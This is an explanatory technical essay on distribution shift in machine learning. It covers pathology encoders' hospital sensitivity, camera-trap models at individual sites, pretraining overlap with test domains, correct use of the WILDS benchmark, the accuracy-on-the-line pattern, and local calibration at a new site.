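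Phikon's success is surprising because its features strongly reflect the hospital a patch came from. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten encoders on patches from the same five Dutch hospitals and gave each a robustness index. An index near 1 means that patches with similar features tend to share their biology, and an index near 0 means that they tend to share their hospital. Phikon scored 0.011, the lowest of the ten, and the best encoder, GenBio-PathFM, scored 0.862.

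Both findings can be true. Features can encode the hospital and the tumour separately, so a classifier can use one without the other. SwAV did well on the slides even though its features also made it easy to tell domains apart. But a classifier may also learn to use the hospital as a clue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found signs of this in ten public encoders. When classifiers built on them mistook one cancer type for another, the errors could be traced to images of the wrong type from the same hospital. The hospital could also be predicted from the features more accurately than the cancer type.

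Larger encoders with more training data may reduce the problem, but they haven't removed it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 encoders, in which robustness rose with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69) but no encoder was fully robust. Standardizing the stain colours and correcting the features for each hospital still left a drop in performance between hospitals.

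Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned all ten encoders to depend less on scanners and stains. The improvement was large for Phikon-v2, a successor to Phikon, whose index on the Dutch patches rose from 0.019 to 0.702. Before fine-tuning, its features formed one cluster for the three hospitals that share a scanner model and a separate cluster for each of the other two. This supports what Tellez and colleagues' results suggested, that scanners cause part of what people call stain variation. After fine-tuning, the clusters matched tumour and normal tissue, although the fine-tuning data included none of the five hospitals.

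The benefit for practical tasks was smaller. Averaged over the ten encoders, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on a set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Neither figure isolates the effect of moving to a new hospital, so it isn't clear how much a better index would help there.

### Wildlife models at individual sites

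In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ecologists mostly need a model that stays accurate at one site over time, which benchmarks like WILDS don't test. They tested BioCLIP 2, a relative of CLIP that can name more than 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps from 17 datasets. Without site-specific training, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

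This test is easier than WILDS because Jeon and colleagues gave the model a list of the species expected at each camera and used MegaDetector to crop the photographs around the animals. The wide spread in scores between sites is therefore more informative than the high scores. Ecologists can't yet tell in advance how well the model will do at a new site, and Jeon and colleagues leave this question open.

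They then fine-tuned the model on each camera's past photographs and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. In a detailed comparison of 20 cameras, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at every camera, from an average of 75.8% to 53.2%. At one camera, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Some animals hadn't yet appeared in the past photographs, others had appeared only a few times, and the background changed with the seasons.

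Fine-tuning greatly raised CLIP's scores on WILDS, but it used 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras and had a much weaker starting point. A project with a few hundred photographs from one camera can still benefit from fine-tuning if it changes only a small part of the model and gives rare species more weight. This approach raised the average over the 20 cameras to 82.2%.

CLIP-based wildlife models also have difficulty generalizing to new regions. *WildIng* attributes this to their reliance on visual features alone, which change with the surroundings. It adds text descriptions of the photographs to the model's input, because a description of an animal should vary less between regions than its picture does.

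### Is the test domain still unseen?

Researchers can read these results in two ways. The practical reading is that broad pretraining is the best available answer to distribution shift. A conservation project wants the highest score on images from its new cameras, and it has no reason to start from a small model just to make the experiment cleaner. The other reading is that the test domains may no longer be unseen after broad pretraining. If the pretraining data included the test hospital, a high score there is little evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital it has never encountered.

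The theory behind LP-FT gives some support to the second view. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained features suit both the training data and the new data, and suggest that this can happen when the model is pretrained on unlabeled examples of both. Their FMoW experiment started from a model pretrained on unlabeled FMoW images, so it is closer to unsupervised adaptation than to domain generalization, even though they used no labels from Africa or Europe in training.

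The evidence is mixed on whether CLIP saw the camera-trap test photographs during pretraining. Its zero-shot score of about 15 makes it unlikely that it learned them with their correct labels, but it could have learned useful features from the photographs alone. The persistent gap between familiar and new cameras doesn't rule this out, because the WILDS training and test photographs come from the same public source. A web collection that included some of them might well include photographs from both familiar and new cameras, which would raise both scores.

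Researchers could check this directly by searching the pretraining data for the test images, or by removing the test domains and training the model again. Outsiders can't do this for the original CLIP because OpenAI hasn't released its training images. Goyal and colleagues ran some of their ImageNet experiments with a version of CLIP trained on LAION, a public collection that outsiders can search. The WILDS team kept overlapping repositories out of its code test set and, partly because of the same concern, left MegaDetector out of the camera-trap baselines.

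Filiot and colleagues say they held out the five Dutch hospitals, but this covers only their own fine-tuning, not the earlier training of the ten encoders. Zheng and colleagues say they don't intend their results as a standard leaderboard entry, because Phikon had trained on outside data, but they don't report checking for overlap.

Whether an encoder saw Camelyon17 during pretraining matters most to a developer whose own data has never been public. Camelyon17 has been available for years and could have entered many training collections, unlike a hospital's private archive. An encoder that scores 97% on Camelyon17 might do just as well on that archive, but the hospital would need to label some of its own recent slides to find out.

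## Running the test and judging a score

The WILDS team no longer actively maintains its leaderboard. Developers now apply the benchmark's rules on their own, so anyone who reads a new score has to check how the developer got it.

### Getting the right data

The WILDS Python package downloads the datasets and divides them into the official sets. The team has moved most of the data from CodaLab to Hugging Face, keeping the same contents, splits and scoring rules. OGB-MolPCBA still comes from the Open Graph Benchmark.

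Older installations may still be set to download from CodaLab. In September 2026, the *Get started* guide on the WILDS website still described version 2.0.0 of the package, although 2.0.1 was available, and referred readers to CodaLab for the exact settings behind the published results. A developer whose download fails can install the updated code from the project's repository or download the archives manually. The Hugging Face collection has only some of the releases, so repeating an experiment on an older release may require a copy that someone saved. The labelled data for all ten datasets totals about 110 gigabytes, and the optional unlabelled data adds roughly 390 more.

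The developer should then compare the size of each set with the published figures. This table uses the package's names for the sets, and its last column gives the number of training runs used for the team's baselines.

| Dataset | "train" | "val" | "test" | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 129,809 | 14,961 | 42,791 | 3 |
| Camelyon17 | 302,436 | 34,904 | 85,054 | 10 |
| RxRx1 | 40,612 | 9,854 | 34,432 | 3 |
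| CivilComments | 269,038 | 45,180 | 133,782 | 5 |
| FMoW | 76,863 | 19,915 | 22,108 | 3 |
| Amazon | 245,502 | 100,050 | 100,050 | 3 |
| Py150 (files) | 79,866 | 5,160 | 39,974 | 3 |

OGB-MolPCBA and GlobalWheat also need three runs, and PovertyMap needs one on each of its five folds.

A reshuffled dataset could have the same split sizes as the original, so matching sizes don't prove that a split is right. For the datasets with unseen domains, the developer should also confirm that no test camera, hospital or reviewer appears in training. The package supplies each example's domain label, so this check takes only a few lines of code.

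Published papers don't always describe the official split. For example, Yuan and colleagues report 323 training locations for iWildCam, which is the total for the whole WILDS version. If they had trained on all 323, their training data would have included the 48 test cameras, and their scores should be too high. But their score for FLYP at new cameras is far below the one Goyal and colleagues measured, so such a leak is unlikely.

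Koh and colleagues' benchmark paper gives the FMoW baseline's worst-region accuracy as 32.3% in the main results and 32.8% elsewhere. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but anyone who reports a half-point improvement on FMoW should say which baseline figure they are comparing against. One caption also wrongly dates the test images from 2013 to 2018, although the official test set starts in 2016.

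### Tuning, repeating and scoring

The developer chooses settings using the OOD validation set and uses the OOD test set only for the final evaluation. This rule is easy to break by accident, because the package's example scripts can score every set after each pass through the training data. A developer who leaves this option on will see test scores while still tuning.

Even an innocent-looking choice can inflate a score a lot. Take a developer who trains the Camelyon17 baseline ten times and publishes the best test score instead of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

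70.3 + 1.54 × 6.4 ≈ 80.2%

The method appears to gain almost 10 points without changing at all.

Three runs are enough to detect large differences on most of the other datasets. On the camera-trap dataset, the ERM baseline has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so two methods that vary this much must differ by about 3 points before the gap is clearly more than chance. On RxRx1, where the standard deviation is 0.4 points, a gap of about 1 point is enough.

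One run of the standard ERM model takes between 2 and 15 hours on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. With the number of runs above, testing one method on all ten datasets takes about 234 hours, not counting tuning. The tumour data is among the quickest at two hours a run, but Koh and colleagues advise against developing a method on it alone because the results vary so much between seeds. They encourage developers to try every dataset that suits their method, though they would still count a large gain on one type of shift as an advance.

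MillionTrees, a later tree-detection benchmark that follows the WILDS format, has rules against two less obvious mistakes. Its *Submission guidelines* forbid developers from adding the validation data to the training set after choosing their settings. On Camelyon17, this would give one method four training hospitals while its competitors had three. The guidelines also forbid standard entries from using batch statistics during testing. A network that rescales its features by the average of the current batch of test images is adapting to the test hospital, much as BN-adapt does on purpose, even if its developer considers it ordinary ERM.

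The package includes an evaluation script that reads the predictions from each run and combines the results into final scores. Using it avoids small differences in how people compute macro F1 or a 10th percentile. The developer should report the ID scores next to the OOD scores, for reasons explained below.

### Declaring what went into the model

Koh and colleagues set up their main leaderboard to compare training methods. Entrants were to use only the WILDS data and the default networks, so that any better score would come from the method. Other approaches, such as new networks or pretraining on more data, went on a separate leaderboard. The two Camelyon17 tracks and the label for entries that used MegaDetector also helped separate the effect of the training method from other causes of a better score.

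Now that nobody sorts the entries, each paper should name any external data, the pretrained weights and what they were trained on, and any unlabeled images, especially those from the test domains. It should also list extra inputs such as map coordinates or outlines of the animals. Without these details, a reader could credit Zheng and colleagues' whole lead over the 2021 baseline on Camelyon17 to their classifier and overlook the pretrained encoder it relied on.

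MillionTrees also accepts new implementations of other people's methods on equal terms, because better tuning may beat the original result. The same policy would be sensible for WILDS, since many published gains come from comparisons with a weak version of ERM.

### Accuracy on the line

A model may score higher than another on out-of-distribution (OOD) data and still be just as sensitive to the shift, because it may be better at the task on both in-distribution and OOD data.

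In a hypothetical test, many ordinary models fall on a straight line, each scoring 20 points lower on new domains (out-of-distribution, or OOD) than on familiar ones (in-distribution, or ID). Model A scores 88% ID and 68% OOD, and Model B scores 80% ID and 66% OOD. Model A is the better choice for a new site because its OOD score is higher. But that score is exactly what the line predicts, while Model B's OOD score is 6 points above the 60% the line predicts from its ID score. Researchers call this 6-point gap "effective robustness", and it makes Model B the better one to study for learning what makes a model less sensitive to the shift.

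Miller, Taori and colleagues named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found strong correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance on several image datasets, including FMoW and iWildCam. The correlations held across different networks, settings and amounts of training data. Koh and colleagues cite this work as their reason for asking developers to report both scores.

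The 2021 baselines show the same thing on a small scale. For each method, this table gives average accuracy on familiar and new domains.

| Method | RxRx1 ID | RxRx1 OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.9% | 29.9% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 34.0% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 50.5% | 95.4% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 9.9% | 8.2% | 57.7% | 50.8% | 91.6% | 64.2% |
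| Group DRO | 28.1% | 23.0% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 93.7% | 68.4% |

On RxRx1, every method keeps between 82% and 84% of its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. IRM scores only 8.2% after the shift, but it does almost as badly on familiar batches, so the shift doesn't explain its low score. On FMoW, every method loses about 7 points, and the ranking stays the same. On Camelyon17, the ranking changes, as CORAL has the highest ID score and the lowest out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

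The later camera-trap results can be checked in the same way. Three of the models in Goyal and colleagues' comparison used plain ERM with different networks, and their macro F1 scores lie close to the line

OOD score = 1.2 × ID score − 25.1

The next table compares four other models with that line.

| Camera-trap model | ID | OOD | OOD predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup | 57.6 | 43.3 | 44.0 | −0.7 |
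| FLYP with weight averaging | 59.9 | 46.0 | 46.8 | −0.8 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 52.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 | +2.5 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP averaged with the original | 55.8 | 46.1 | 41.9 | +4.2 |

FLYP and the averaged CLIP model score almost the same at new cameras, but only the averaged model scores above the line. Three models are too few to fix a line precisely, but the averaged model can also be compared directly with the largest ERM model in Goyal and colleagues' table. Both score 55.8 at familiar cameras, and the ERM model scores only 41.4 at new ones.

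Because the line's slope is greater than 1, a model that moves up the line narrows its gap without becoming any less sensitive in this sense. The line alone predicts that the gap would shrink by about 2.6 points between the 2021 baseline and FLYP, and the actual decrease was 2.1 points.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations on Camelyon17 and on some artificially corrupted images. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues found sets of models, including on Camelyon17, in which better ID scores went with worse OOD scores. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

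Both patterns can arise from the same data. A model can improve on familiar slides by learning the shapes of tumour cells, which also helps at a new hospital. It can also improve by learning that tumours at the training hospitals tend to have a certain tint, which may hurt at a new one. The two scores rise together if the models being compared differ mainly in how well they have learned the shapes, but one rises as the other falls if they differ mainly in how much they rely on the tint. A rising line therefore depends on the choice of models as well as on the shift.

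In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) used the pattern to criticize benchmarks. Many training methods, including IRM, aim to stop models from relying on spurious correlations such as the tint. To test such a method, a benchmark needs a shift under which relying on those correlations seriously hurts accuracy. The models that rely on them most should then have high ID scores and low OOD scores, and the researchers prove that under their conditions a strong rising line shouldn't appear. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined do show one. On this view, ERM keeps winning because the benchmarks don't penalize the reliance on spurious correlations that the other methods are supposed to correct.

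This is a good argument against treating a failure on FMoW or RxRx1 as proof that a method can't remove spurious correlations, but a weaker one against the benchmark itself. Someone who has to classify photographs from new cameras wants to know how well a model does there, whatever the cause of its errors, so a steady loss of 15 points still matters to them. Teney and colleagues' point also applies, since a line drawn through ordinary models can hide misleading patterns that all of them use to a similar degree. This may be true of the camera traps. Ordinary models fall near a rising line, yet Gao and colleagues raised the score at new cameras by 6.3 points by pasting animals onto other backgrounds, which suggests that the backgrounds were misleading the models.

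### From the test score to a new site

How well a score predicts performance at a new site depends on the number of test domains and how the team chose them. Ranking the domains is a simple way to see this.

A developer can use the domain labels to compute accuracy separately for each of the 48 test cameras in iWildCam. If a new camera is another random draw from the same network, its accuracy is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 49 cameras. It therefore has a 1 in 49 chance (about 2%) of doing worse than the worst test camera, and a 5 in 49 chance (about 10%) of doing worse than the fifth-worst. The developer can use this to give a project a realistic low estimate for one new camera, which the official score can't provide because it pools all the photographs.

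The calculation works for a distribution of any shape, but only within the same camera network. It doesn't cover cameras on another continent or species the model has never seen.

By the same reasoning, if the team had picked its single test hospital at random, a model would have a 1 in 2 chance of scoring worse at a new hospital. The team deliberately chose an unusual hospital, so a typical one may well be easier, but nobody can say by how much. To reduce the chance of a model scoring worse at a new hospital than at every test hospital to 10%, the team would need nine test hospitals chosen at random.

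A score of 70% at one test hospital is still enough to refute a claim that a classifier works at every hospital. A score of 97% there gives much less assurance that the claim is true, and Koh and colleagues warn that testing at one outside hospital might not be enough. The results can also be used to compare two methods fairly on that hospital's slides, provided that each method has enough runs.

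### What the new site must measure for itself

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of local data. If a model is right on 80% of 100 independent photographs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, and with 400 photographs it is about 4. The photographs need to be independent because ten frames from one burst give little more information than one frame. Similarly, a thousand patches from a single slide give little information about how accurate the model will be on the next patient. A hospital should therefore sample many patients and keep the natural mix of healthy and cancerous tissue, so that it also learns how many false alarms to expect.

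Often the user wants a total more than an accuracy figure, such as the share of photographs that contain deer. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, build on a way of combining a few local labels with many predictions:

estimate = average prediction on unlabeled data + average of (true answer − prediction) on labelled data

Suppose a model detects deer in 34% of 10,000 unlabeled photographs from a new camera. On another 200 photographs, labeled by an ecologist, it detects deer that aren't there in 7% and misses deer in 3%. The corrected estimate of the share of photographs with deer is 34 + 3 − 7 = 30%. This correction removes the model's bias, however inaccurate the model is, as long as both sets of photographs are random samples from the same camera. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 using the 200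 labels alone.

A distribution shift can remove that advantage. If the model were wrong on 30% of the photographs at this camera, the standard error would rise to about 3.9 points, and the ecologist would do better to ignore the model. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore also use the local labels to correct the model. They divide the labels into several parts and correct the model for each part using only the others, so they never check a prediction against a label that influenced it. They then weight the original model and the correction separately. They prove that with the best weights and a large enough sample, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone.

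A site can also let the model pass uncertain cases to a person. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that this raises accuracy under distribution shift, but that the share of referred cases is hard to keep at the planned level. A cut-off that sends 5% of slides to a pathologist at the training hospitals might send 30% at a new one. Jones and colleagues found that letting a model abstain on toxic comments can make its results for minority groups even worse. The site needs local labels to set the cut-off and to check whom the remaining errors affect.

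Those labels go out of date. Koh and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell after a switch between two electronic record systems, and others in which the scanner or technician affected a model's results within the same hospital. A hospital that replaces its scanner should label a new sample before relying on the old score.
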